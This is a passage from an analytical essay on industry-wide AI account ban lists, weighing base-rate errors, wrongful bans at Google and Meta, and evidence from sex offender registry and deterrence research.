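So about eleven of every twelve flagged users have done nothing dangerous, even though the detector correctly clears 99.99% of harmless users. A company that wanted to sound reassuring could publish only the 99.99% figure.

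The table shows what happens to this result when the detector improves or when people review its flags.

| Change | Dangerous users flagged or banned | Others flagged or banned | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 99,999 | 8% |
| Detector catches every dangerous user | 10,000 | 99,999 | 9% |
| Detector makes a tenth as many false flags | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| Reviewers clear 95% of the harmless users | 8,100 | 5,000 | 62% |
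| Reviewers clear 99% of the harmless users | 8,100 | 1,000 | 89% |

Catching more dangerous users hardly helps, because there are so few of them, but review helps a lot. The last two rows use the original detector and the assumption that reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous users they see, so review also lets 900 of them go. The workload is manageable here, since about ten people could review all 109,000 flags in a year at ten minutes each. Reviewing 11.4 million bans in six months at the same speed would take roughly 2,000 full-time reviewers, which is presumably why companies don't do it.

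The calculation assumes that reviewers judge each case independently of the classifier, but they see the same conversation that misled it and know that it was flagged. If the classifier mistakes a novelist's murder scene for a plan, a tired reviewer with two hundred more conversations to check may do the same. Reviewers would correct more of the errors if they had new evidence, such as the rest of the user's history or an explanation from the user.

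Registries have much less of this problem because they start from people whom a court has convicted. If the same detector had to pick out the dangerous people in a group where 5% were dangerous, it would be right more than 99% of the time. But a method that worked well on registrants could fail badly at screening everyone who uses a popular product.

### What sharing does to the remaining errors

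In the version of the example where reviewers clear 95% of the harmless users, the company still bans 5,000 people by mistake. That means 5,000 wrongful exclusions if the company keeps its bans to itself, and 30,000 if five other companies apply them automatically, assuming those people use all six services or would like to.

The other five companies make mistakes too. If each of the six wrongly bans 5,000 different people, sharing bans raises the number of wrongful exclusions from 30,000 to 180,000, because each person loses access to six services instead of one.

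Sharing multiplies correct and mistaken bans alike, so the ratio between them stays the same, but the benefits and harms don't grow in proportion. A dangerous user needs only one service that still works, so the first five refusals may achieve very little if a sixth company is outside the scheme. Someone banned by mistake is worse off with every further refusal. Lantern's rule that each company must investigate for itself avoids most of this problem.

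### The father and the medical photographs

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022), a New York Times article, describes a San Francisco father it calls Mark. In February 2021, Mark noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and Mark took them on his phone, which copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google closed the account, and he lost his email, contacts, phone number and years of family pictures.

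The photographs were new, so they matched no existing hash. A classifier flagged them and a human reviewer agreed. A wider search of the account then found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Google also considered a problem. Mark thought it was probably a private family moment he had filmed one morning. Google's process included the human review that critics of automated bans usually ask for, but the trained reviewer still made the mistake because the photographs didn't show that a doctor had requested them.

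The San Francisco police searched Mark's Google data under a warrant, concluded that no crime had occurred and closed the case. Mark sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore the account and told the newspaper that it stood by its decision. No registry would have listed him, because no court convicted him or even heard a charge. On a shared list, he would have been labeled for child abuse at several companies, though only one of them would have seen the photographs.

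Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had been through almost the same thing. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and Google closed more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, many of them no doubt correctly. But we know about both men because they were willing to talk to a reporter about an accusation that most people would hide, so there are probably more similar cases than have been made public.

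### Mistaken bans at Meta in 2026

By June 2026, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that Meta's human moderators used to handle, and the company wanted to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

Several people who lost accounts went public. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not appeal again. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts for alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent identity documents, complained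 to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but Constantin recounts that nothing worked until the New York Times got involved. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review.

Meta answers that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. The 13% figure may well be accurate. It means the new tools make 87 mistakes where people would have made 100, which is an improvement if Meta makes the same number of decisions as before. But without the underlying error rate, readers can't tell how many accounts those mistakes affect.

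The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, received similar complaints when it considered its first decision about a permanent account ban, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments. Many were from people who said they had never posted child sexual exploitation content but that Meta had banned them for it. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts and broken the rules. These comments are a poor basis for estimating how often bans are wrong, since people with grievances wrote them and some may have been guilty, but they fit the cases that reporters have checked.

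Some commenters had opened new accounts to get help, and Meta closed those too because its rules forbid returning after a ban. If the first ban was a mistake, the second was unjust even though it followed the rules. Such a person would have two entries on a shared list, and a company that saw only the list would probably take the second as proof that the person was a persistent offender.

The Board upheld the ban in the case before it, in which the user had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta missed both until the journalist complained to employees she happened to know. A company can therefore ban harmless people while missing a serious threat, and lowering the threshold for bans to catch more threats means banning more harmless people. The Board also recommended that social media companies set up a programme to share information about accounts that credibly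 threaten serious violence. It coupled this recommendation with demands for detailed reasons and fair appeals, and it would be a mistake to quote one without the other.

A more public error followed on 17 October, when Meta suspended the No Kings coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes during a day of protest the coalition had organised. The administrators could not get back in for several hours. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. He corrected this the next day, saying that security systems had reacted to a Claude tool that was reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts.

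The coalition got its account back quickly compared with the Hansons, and Brazil's presidential campaigns did even better. Wallace writes that after the country's electoral court intervened, Meta listed among its measures a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Platforms can evidently provide fast human review for users they consider important enough.

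### TransUnion and the sanctions list

Even an accurate list can harm people who aren't on it. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, which included an alert that Ramirez's name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others Americans may not do business with. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car in her own name.

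Ramirez was not on the list. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, and checking dates of birth would have ruled out many of the matches. When he asked for his file, TransUnion sent him a copy that left out the alert, then told him about it in a separate letter.

He sued on behalf of the 8,185 people who were in the same position over seven months of 2011. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses. The alerts about the other 6,332 stayed in its internal files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the first group had suffered the concrete harm needed to seek damages in federal court over the alerts. The majority compared the unsent alerts to a defamatory letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer.

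The court therefore recognised a bad match as an injury only if TransUnion had shared it. How this applies to AI companies depends on law written for credit bureaus. The case also shows why the choice of identifiers matters. The Treasury had listed the right people, but TransUnion did not use all the details in each entry. An AI company would repeat the mistake if it received a banned user's name from a competitor and refused every customer with that name.

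### Sorting people by risk

A list can also be wrong about how dangerous a person is, even when it describes their conduct correctly. The Adam Walsh Act puts the heaviest duties on people in its top tier, so it matters whether they reoffend more than people in lower tiers. Zgoba and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Adam Walsh Act*, using records of 1,789 men whom Florida, Minnesota, New Jersey and South Carolina had released from prison after sexual offences. They assigned each man to a federal tier and also scored him on the Static-99R, a scale that adds up ten facts from his record, including his age at release, earlier sexual offences and whether any victim was a stranger. Researchers chose these items because they had predicted reoffending in earlier groups.

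About 5% of the men had a recorded sexual reoffense within five years, and about 10% within ten. Men in Tier II reoffended more often than men in Tier III, although the higher tier is supposed to indicate higher risk. In Florida, men in higher tiers reoffended less often. The Static-99R predicted reoffending moderately well, and both it and the states' own systems did better than the federal tiers.

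A likely reason is that the tier follows from the offence of conviction. Someone can commit a terrible offence without being especially likely to commit another, and the charge often reflects a plea bargain as much as what happened. The Static-99R puts more weight on history and age. It's far from precise, and a man with a high score may well never reoffend, but it at least measures the risk of reoffending, which the tiers are supposed to represent.

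AI companies would probably repeat the federal mistake, because it is easy to sort bans by the rule the user broke. That would rank someone who once asked about a nerve agent above someone who spent months refining a romance scam. The nerve agent question concerns a much worse harm, but the scammer is probably more likely to reoffend. No AI company has published a tested risk scale for its users. To build one, a company would have to know what people did after it banned them, and it usually can't see that.

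Federal standards also call for registering some offenders who were as young as 14 when they committed a serious sexual offence. Juvenile courts handle many of these cases and don't issue criminal convictions, so the entry rule is looser for children than for adults. Finkelhor, Ormrod and Chaffin (2009), in *Juveniles Who Commit Sex Offenses Against Minors*, found that juveniles made up more than a third of those known to the police for sexual offences against minors.

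Most young people who commit a sexual offence are not caught committing another. *Quantifying the Decline in Juvenile Sexual Recidivism Rates* (Caldwell, 2016) combined 106 studies covering more than 33,000 young offenders and found that just under 5% had a new recorded sexual offence over an average of about five years. In the studies from 2000 onwards, the figure was 2.75%. Official records miss offences that nobody reports, so the true rates are higher. On these numbers, a rule that treats a 14-year-old's offence as a sign of lasting danger would be wrong about most of the people it covers.

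An AI ban list would soon face the same question. BSR expected minors to make up a larger share of offenders in cases of AI-generated abuse material. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate has done her real harm, and an entry recording it would be accurate. But a company reading that entry ten years later would know almost nothing else about the person, who would by then be an adult.

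## What registration and public notification did to offending

Even an accurate list is worth keeping only if it prevents harm. Researchers have tested this for sex offender registries since the mid-1990s, and most have found that publishing the details of convicted people doesn't make those people reoffend less, and may make them reoffend more. Registration with the police alone looks more promising, but the evidence for it comes largely from one study. There is also some evidence that the prospect of exposure deters people who are not yet on a registry.

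### Prescott and Rockoff's 15 states

Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, did the most to separate these effects. They used FBI data on 328,260 sex offences that police in 15 states recorded between 1991 and 2005.

States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could compare states whose laws had just changed with states whose laws had not. Texas began registration in 1991, opened its register to the public in 1995 and had it online by 1999, while Michigan began registration only in 1995. If reported offences fell in one state just after its law took effect, but did not fall at the same time in the comparison states, the law is a plausible cause. The dates probably didn't follow local crime trends, because legislatures were often reacting to a single notorious crime or to a federal deadline. The dates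 were hard to establish, and when Prescott and Rockoff checked theirs against three earlier studies, all four agreed on the year registration began in only 14 of 51 jurisdictions.

The FBI records don't include whether an offender was already on a registry, so Prescott and Rockoff used the size of each registry instead. If a law takes effect while the registry is empty, any change in offending must come from people who are not on it. As the registry fills, any effect on registrants should grow. Starting sizes varied widely. Massachusetts applied its law to old convictions and began with nearly 8,000 registrants, while Michigan began with none.

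In simplified form, their equation is:

offences = b₀R + b₁N + (b₂R + b₃N) × S + controls

R equals 1 when a registration law is in force and 0 otherwise, N is defined the same way for notification laws, and S is the number of registrants per 10,000 people. The controls include income, unemployment, the age and ethnic mix of the population, rates of other crimes, and fixed differences between police agencies. The offence rate is the number of offences reported per 10,000 people each year, and it averaged 9.17. The p-value in the table is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero.

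| Term | Whose behaviour it captures | Estimate | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₀: registration, empty registry | People not registered | +0.362 | 0.439 | 0.43 |
| b₂: registration, per registrant per 10,000 | Registrants | −0.098 | 0.040 | 0.03 |
| b₁: notification, empty registry | People not registered | −1.171 | 0.406 | 0.02 |
| b₃: notification, per registrant per 10,000 | Registrants | +0.082 | 0.032 | 0.03 |

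The average registry had about 16 people per 10,000. At that size, registration alone reduces offences by about 1.21 (0.362 − 0.098 × 16 ≈ −1.21), or 13% (p = 0.07). The threat of registration has no measurable effect on people outside the registry, so the whole benefit comes from registrants.

Notification has the opposite pattern. It reduces offences by 1.17, or 12.8%, among people who are not registered, but each publicly identified registrant per 10,000 people adds 0.082 offences, so the reduction disappears once the registry exceeds about 14 people per 10,000. The average registry is larger than that, and adding notification to it raises offences by 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.65). With both laws in force, offences are 1.06 lower than with neither (p = 0.11).

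Registration mainly protected people near the offender. For each additional registrant per 10,000, offences by neighbours, acquaintances and others whom the victim knew less closely fell by 0.041 (p = 0.02). The estimate for relatives, partners and friends was −0.025 (p = 0.30), and for strangers it was +0.008 (p = 0.48). This pattern would make sense if police who have a list of local offenders look at them first after a local crime. Prescott and Rockoff found no sign that registrants turned to strangers instead, as critics had feared.

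### Why exposure might increase reoffending

Prescott and Rockoff explain their results with an economic model in which people offend more when crime is attractive relative to a law-abiding life, and less when victims are hard to reach or punishment is likely or severe. Registration makes punishment more likely for people the police already know. Notification makes punishment more severe for people with no conviction, who stand to lose their job, home and reputation if convicted.

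A registrant has already lost these things and won't get them back by behaving well. Notification therefore adds little to the penalty for a new offence, and it makes prison less of a threat, because a man who is unemployed, isolated and harassed by his neighbours has less to lose. A ban from every AI service is a far milder loss, but it has the same weakness, because someone with no accounts left can't be deterred by the threat of losing one.

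Each exposed registrant per 10,000 raised offences against neighbours, acquaintances and strangers alike by between 0.6% and 0.8% of the average. If notification had helped people avoid registrants, offences against neighbours and acquaintances should have fallen relative to offences against strangers. The similar increases fit a general worsening of registrants' lives better than they fit avoidance. In an article on the effects of South Carolina's registration policy, Letourneau and colleagues (2010) note that, according to most researchers, few people meaningfully change their habits after looking at a registry. There may therefore have been little avoidance to measure.

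### How far to trust the estimates

The researchers ran the same analysis on car theft, drug offences, fraud, weapons offences, forgery and larceny, crimes that sex offender laws should hardly affect. Only two of the 24 estimates were statistically significant, and neither matched the pattern for sex offences. Dropping any one state from the sample did not change the main results.

The findings were weaker when the researchers allowed each state its own trend over time. The deterrent effect of notification shrank by more than half, to −0.51 (p = 0.14), and the effect of registration on registrants shrank to −0.065 (p = 0.09). The rise in reoffending under notification also shrank, to +0.050, but remained significant (p = 0.01). Prescott and Rockoff prefer the version without these trends, because registries grew so steadily that a trend absorbs much of the variation they need. That argument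 is reasonable, but the finding that notification deters offending depends on it more than the finding that notification increases reoffending.

The rise under notification could also reflect changes in reporting. Victims report fewer than half of rapes and sexual assaults to the police, and a parent who learns that a registrant lives nearby may become more suspicious and report more. If so, the rise should appear mainly in child molestation cases, but the estimates for molestation and rape were similar, at 0.047 and 0.040. If the extra reports were frivolous, arrests per report should have fallen, but they didn't.

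The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not directly observe registrants reoffending. Their claims about registrants depend on assuming that registry size affects only the people on the registry, and they had to estimate that size for many months from incomplete records. Agan and Prescott (2021), in *Offenders and SORN Laws*, a review of research on sex offender registration and notification, add that states used registration without notification for only a few years. They say the fall in reoffending may have been a temporary response to a new kind of police monitoring. No state uses registration alone today, so the test would be hard to repeat.

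Bouffard and Askew's study of Harris County, Texas, is one of the few others they describe that looked at registration alone. Registration began there four years before notification, and the study found no drop in charges against repeat offenders. It covers only one county, but it is a reason not to treat the benefit of police registration as settled.

### Agan's three data sets

Agan (2011) tested this in three ways in *Sex Offender Registries*. She first compared yearly crime figures across nearly all US states before and after they introduced registries and put them online. Reported rapes did not fall. Arrests for a broader group of sex offences did fall after registries went online, but when she separated the effect on registrants from the effect on everyone else, the only remaining effect was an increase in reoffending. Yearly state totals are a coarse measure of these effects, and the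 figures for reported offences covered only rape.

Agan's second data set gives more direct evidence. It follows people released from prison in 15 states in 1994 after serving time for sex offences. Some states already had registries and others didn't, so she could compare people released at the same time under different laws. She found no significant difference in new arrests or convictions.

Zgoba and Mitchell (2021), in *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, convert Agan's result into an odds ratio, which divides the odds of reoffending with the law by the odds without it. A value below 1 means the odds were lower with the law. For new sex-offence arrests among the 9,623 people in her study, they calculate 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.22. The data are compatible with anything from a 16% fall in the odds to a 22% rise. Because these people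 left prison in 1994, most of them faced registration without a public website, at least at first. The result is therefore mild evidence against the benefit that Prescott and Rockoff found, unless registration also helped the police catch a larger share of those who reoffended.

Agan's third data set matched crime locations in Washington, D.C. with registrants' home addresses. Where registrants lived did not help to predict where sex crimes happened, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Sex offender registries have virtually no effect on public safety*. This tests whether the information is useful to neighbours more than whether the registry changes anyone's behaviour. Agan and Prescott later found that, after Maryland introduced notification, reported sex offences in Baltimore County rose in neighbourhoods with many registrants relative to those with few. This fits their theory that exposure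 increases reoffending, though a neighbourhood count can't show who committed the crimes.

Agan also argued that states should not extend the model to other crimes, though a handful had already done so with registries for methamphetamine offences. Evaluations of those registries are hard to find, so conclusions about registries in general have to rest on the research on sex offenders.

### New York's arrests

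Sandler, Freeman and Socia, in *Does a Watched Pot Boil?* (2008), examined every arrest in New York for an offence that requires registration, month by month from 1986 to 2006. The state's registration and notification law took effect in January 1996. The researchers modelled the seasonal and long-term patterns in the arrests and then tested whether the level changed when the law came in. They did this separately for people with and without an earlier conviction for a registrable offence.

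None of the study's nine series for sex offences changed significantly. Arrests of previously convicted people averaged 26.4 a month, and the estimated change was −0.14, but the reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about five or six arrests a month either way. The law could therefore have cut or raised reoffending by a fifth without the study detecting it. The estimate for people with no earlier conviction is more precise, ranging from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%.

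Arrests for child molestation came closest to a significant change, falling by an estimated 10 a month from an average of 42 and just missing the usual threshold. Almost all of the fall was among people with no earlier conviction. The paper reports this as no effect, by statistical convention, but a drop of nearly a quarter deserves more attention than that. However, one near miss among nine series is not very surprising. The study also has no comparison state, and because New York introduced registration and notification together, it can't separate their effects.

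### South Carolina's deterrence and its plea bargains

Unlike the New York study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policies* (Letourneau, Levenson and colleagues, 2010) found signs of deterrence in South Carolina. First-time arrests for sex crimes were about 11% lower in 1995–2005 than in 1990–1994, or roughly three fewer a month. Assault and robbery showed no similar fall, according to one researcher's account published by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. This makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation.

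There was no further decline after the state put its registry online in 1999. The researcher described the findings as a replication of Prescott and Rockoff, but the two studies disagree about the cause. Prescott and Rockoff found that notification deterred people and registration did not, while the South Carolina team credited the original 1995 policy and found no effect from the website. The dates may explain some of the disagreement. Prescott and Rockoff date the start of registration in South Carolina to July 1994 and public access to paper records to June 1996. Most of the team's "after" period therefore included some public notification, and the team could not tell which part of the policy deterred people.

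The policy did not measurably reduce reoffending among people already convicted. Registered offenders were no less likely to reoffend than unregistered offenders, and 8% of them faced new charges for sex crimes over an average of 8.4 years.

Letourneau and colleagues also found that prosecutors became more likely to reduce sex charges to non-sex charges. The predicted probability of a reduction was 9% before the law, 15% in the first years of registration, and 19% once the registry was online. A likely reason is that registration made a sex conviction so much worse for defendants that they bargained harder to avoid one, and some prosecutors and judges may have thought registration too harsh. Plea bargaining could have become more common for other reasons over those 15 years, but the increases coincided with the two changes in the law.

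A defendant who pleads guilty to ordinary assault stays off the registry, so making the consequences of listing harsher perversely led to fewer guilty people being listed. Reviewers at an AI company might react the same way if they knew that a ban would also shut the user out of every other service. They might let a borderline case off with a warning, or record a milder violation that the company does not share. The list would then lose some accurate entries along with the doubtful ones.

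### The exception in Minnesota

Agan and Prescott call Duwe and Donnay (2008) the only plausibly credible evidence that notification can reduce reoffending. At the time, Minnesota actively notified communities about only the 10% of offenders it considered most dangerous. Duwe and Donnay compared 155 of these people with similar offenders released before notification began, and with lower-risk offenders released without it. Zgoba and Mitchell put the odds ratio for a new sex offence arrest at 0.30, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.68, so even at the upper end the odds were about a third lower.

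The comparison groups are the weak point because officials had discretion over whom to assign to notification, and the earlier group left prison in a different period. The law also changed between 1997 and 2000, when the state launched a website. Still, a narrow list could plausibly work better than a broad one. Police and neighbours can watch a few dangerous people more closely than a few thousand, and fewer harmless people suffer the consequences. Using very different data, Prescott and Rockoff similarly recommended registering most offenders with the police but telling the public about only a small subset. The main lesson from Minnesota for AI companies would be to share a small number of carefully assessed cases.

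### The meta-analysis and its problems

The result readers are most likely to see quoted comes from Zgoba and Mitchell, who combined 18 studies from 25 years of research. The pooled odds ratio was 0.96 (interval 0.69 to 1.35) for any reoffending and 0.98 (0.61 to 1.57) for sexual reoffending alone. They conclude that registration and notification policies have no effect on recidivism.

The intervals don't support such a firm conclusion, because they are consistent with anything from a fall of almost a third in the odds of reoffending to a rise of about a third. The studies' results also vary widely. In one, a doctoral dissertation on Maryland, registration multiplied the odds of rearrest by 25.5, which is hard to believe of any law. Zgoba and Mitchell noticed that this result was far from the others but kept it in their analysis.

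That choice determines whether the effect is significant. Pooling the other 17 odds ratios with a standard random-effects method gives 0.78 (interval 0.63 to 0.97), which would count as a significant reduction in reoffending. Also omitting the study with the lowest odds ratio gives 0.85 (0.69 to 1.06), which is not significant. The average is a poor guide because its significance changes with each omission.

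Some of the figures used in the meta-analysis are also doubtful. The lowest odds ratio, 0.18, comes from the Harris County study, which concluded that the laws had made no difference. Letourneau and colleagues found no effect on reoffending in South Carolina, yet the meta-analysis lists their study as showing a significant 15% rise in the odds. Zgoba and Mitchell deliberately used raw comparisons because the original studies adjusted for different things. This makes the studies easier to combine, but it discards the adjustments that made some of them credible.

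Zgoba and Mitchell seem to have mistaken Prescott and Rockoff's estimate of a change in the crime rate among people who were not registered for the odds that registered people would reoffend. The odds ratio they list is 1.499. In Prescott and Rockoff's analysis without controls for other crimes, the estimate for an empty registry is 0.405 offences per 10,000 people, and e raised to the power 0.405 is 1.499. The confidence limits match in the same way. Zgoba and Mitchell also counted all 328,260 crime reports as people, which accounts for 69% of the "474,640 formerly incarcerated individuals" in their summary. The error hardly changes the average, since their method gives the studies similar weights, but the evidence base is much smaller than it looks.

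Other reviewers describe this literature differently. Agan and Prescott consider the findings coherent, since almost no study finds that notification reduces reoffending, though they also wrote the two largest studies. Flattery and Noel (2020), in *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policies*, reviewed 27 publications and called the findings indeterminate. The evidence rules out a large benefit from broad public notification, since so many different methods would probably have detected one, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

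### Why the studies disagree

Sexual reoffending is rare in official records, so most studies are too small to detect a change in it. An early Iowa study compared 233 registrants with 201 people from before the registry and found reoffending rates of 3% and 3.5%, or about seven people in each group. A study would need roughly 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4%. Hardly any studies come close to that size, and when a small study finds no significant effect, the result is usually very weak evidence about whether registration changed reoffending.

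Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Prescott and Rockoff counted crimes reported to the police, Sandler and colleagues counted arrests, and others counted convictions. Suppose registration cuts reoffending by 20% but helps the police catch 25% more of those who still offend. Arrests would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and a study of arrests would show no effect. This is a realistic worry, since Agan and Prescott cite work in six states linking police use of registries to quicker results in cases with unknown attackers. Convictions for sex crimes, by contrast, can fall while offending stays the same if prosecutors agree to more non-sex charges, as they did in South Carolina.

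Many studies also treat registration and notification as a single law. If police files reduce reoffending and public websites increase it by about as much, a study of the two together will find no effect, as most have. This would reconcile Prescott and Rockoff's results with the many null findings. But those findings would look the same if neither measure did anything, so they don't confirm the theory.

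An AI company that wanted to evaluate a shared ban list would have to solve all of these problems before the list started. It could, for example, introduce sharing for some types of violation earlier than for others and compare the results. Companies that started sharing everything on the same day would lose the kind of comparison that made the registry research possible.

### Most offenders are not on the list

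People on registries commit only some sex offences, which limits how much registries can reduce the total by changing their behaviour. In New York, 95.9% of arrests for registrable sex offences were of people with no earlier conviction for one. A law that prevented all reoffending by convicted people would therefore have cut these arrests by about 4%, and one that cut reoffending by a fifth would have cut them by less than 1%.

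Prescott and Rockoff attribute a 13% fall in all reported sex offences to better behaviour by registrants. If New York's share applied in their 15 states, the largest possible fall would be about a third of that. The two figures can be partly reconciled, because police made an arrest in only about a quarter of the incidents in Prescott and Rockoff's data, and repeat offenders may be responsible for a larger share of the unsolved ones. Their estimate is also imprecise, and the lower end of its range would fit. But it is likely that the true effect of registration is well below 13%, or that some of it came from people who were not registered.

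The New York figure counts people as "first-time" offenders if no court had convicted them before, and many of them had probably offended without anyone reporting it. The share also depends on which offenders a study examines. Zgoba and Mitchell describe a study of 136 Massachusetts men whom the state had classed as sexual psychopaths, 27% of whom had an earlier conviction that would have put them on the registry. A list of known offenders can cover more of the worst cases than of the average case, but it would still have missed nearly three-quarters of these men.

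For AI misuse, the share could be much higher or lower than 4%. A ban requires far less proof than a conviction, and companies issue bans by the million, so more of the people who go on to do serious harm might already have been banned, as Van Rootselaar had. But a person can also use a chatbot once, for one crime, and not come to a company's attention until afterwards. An AI company could check how many of the people behind its most serious cases it had banned before, which would give a rough ceiling on what a list of its own past bans could prevent. No company appears to have published that number.

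## Whether the threat of an industry-wide ban would deter misuse

Prescott and Rockoff's estimates suggest that the prospect of public exposure discourages some people from committing a first sex offence. An industry-wide AI ban might work similarly, by threatening a loss that users want to avoid. Criminologists call this general deterrence, the effect of a threatened penalty on people who have not yet received it. A ban can also prevent harm by keeping someone out, whether or not that person ever thought about the penalty.

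Most research on deterrence concerns police and prisons. In *Deterrence*, a chapter that restates his 2013 review of the evidence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. One possible reason is that an arrest brings shame, and people can lose jobs and friends over it, whatever a court later decides. An account ban mostly lacks this effect, since the banned person's friends and employer usually never hear of it.

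Several of the studies that Nagin trusts most found that harsher penalties had little or no deterrent effect. Young people in Florida face much heavier punishment once they turn 18, but Lee and McCrary found hardly any drop in offending at that age. In a national survey, Hjalmarsson found that young men who reached legal adulthood raised their estimate of the chance of being jailed for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, with no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, also had no apparent effect. Nagin thinks these results reflect diminishing returns, where some penalty deters more than none but lengthening an already long one adds little.

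Penalties also deter only people who know about them and expect to get caught. According to the National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's review, even very severe punishment is ineffective if offenders see only a slim chance of being caught. This makes a confidential ban list harder to use as a deterrent. Companies could announce that the list exists while keeping the names secret, but users would have to believe that it worked, and detecting misusers would not add to deterrence unless other people heard about it.

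### Better detection or longer bans

A person who weighs up the consequences will misuse a chatbot if

G > p × L

where G is the gain from the misuse, p is the chance of detection as the person sees it, and L is the loss from a ban. When one company bans someone, L is small because a competitor's model may be nearly as good. An industry-wide ban makes L much larger, though an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, would still replace some of what the person lost.

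The numbers in this example are invented. A user would gain $50 from a misuse and thinks there is a 10% chance of being caught. Losing one company's service for a year would cost him $60, and losing every company's would cost him $300. He cares half as much about each year as about the one before, so a permanent industry-wide ban would cost him $300 + $150 + $75 and so on, for a total of $600.

| Policy | Chance of detection | Loss from a ban | Expected loss |
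|---|---|---|---|
| One company, one year | 10% | $60 | $6 |
| All companies, one year | 10% | $300 | $30 |
| All companies, permanent | 10% | $600 | $60 |
| All companies, one year, twice the detection | 20% | $300 | $60 |

Either of the last two policies would deter him, but they cost the company different amounts. Suppose it bans 100,000 people a year, and half of them would return after a year, behave themselves and bring in $100 of profit annually for five years. If the company made the bans permanent, it would lose 50,000 × $500, or $25 million. Doubling detection might cost $10 million in staff and software. It could also lead to another 100,000 one-year bans, which would lose the company a further $5 million if half of those people were worth keeping. The total is $15 million, and it would be lower if the threat reduced misuse.

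This result depends on the number of bans. If the company banned only 10,000 people, permanent bans would cost $2.5 million and better detection about $10.5 million, assuming staff and software costs stayed the same. Permanent bans might therefore be cheaper for a company that bans few people or reserves them for its worst cases. Neither total includes the harm to people banned by mistake, which lasts as long as the ban does.

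The extra detection would have to come from better investigation, because lowering the threshold for flagging users would also lead to more mistaken bans. The example also assumes that a banned user can't get back in. If he can replace his account for $5, L is about $5 in every row, and a $50 gain would exceed his expected loss even if detection were certain.

Sherman and Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in Minneapolis in which police roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime locations, and crime calls there fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly through this kind of visible presence, and much less by investigating crimes afterwards. AI companies do most of their monitoring out of sight, so it may deter less misuse than it could.

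### What four kinds of misuser would lose

When a government employee is banned for misusing a chatbot at work, most of the loss falls on the employer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider effort apparently had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on its own machines, so losing access to every American chatbot would have deprived it of little more than editing help.

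A ban can also come too late to stop the misuse. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so the ban ended Claude's help with programming but did not stop the surveillance.

Individual users may have more to lose from an industry-wide ban than the institutions behind them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes users with apparent links to the Chinese government who seemed to be acting individually and mostly used ChatGPT to draft proposals and look things up. An official who also relied on the chatbot for other work might miss it, though he would probably face worse consequences for refusing an order. Anthropic found a small freelance team in Russia designing a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to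 the team had been used only for ordinary freelance work. An industry-wide ban would have threatened these people's normal income, a serious penalty. But they had already disguised their location to get around Anthropic's ban on users in Russia, so they had reason to doubt that another ban would keep them out.

For organised scammers, G is large and bans are a routine part of business. OpenAI banned a network, very likely in Cambodia, that lured Indonesian men into paying for a fake dating service. Judging by the scammers' messages, which OpenAI could not verify, they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. They used ChatGPT to write adverts, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and produce daily reports that included their own estimates of how much more they could extract from each victim.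 But OpenAI thought targeted social media adverts were a key reason people engaged with the scam, so losing its advertising accounts might have hurt the network more than losing access to every chatbot.

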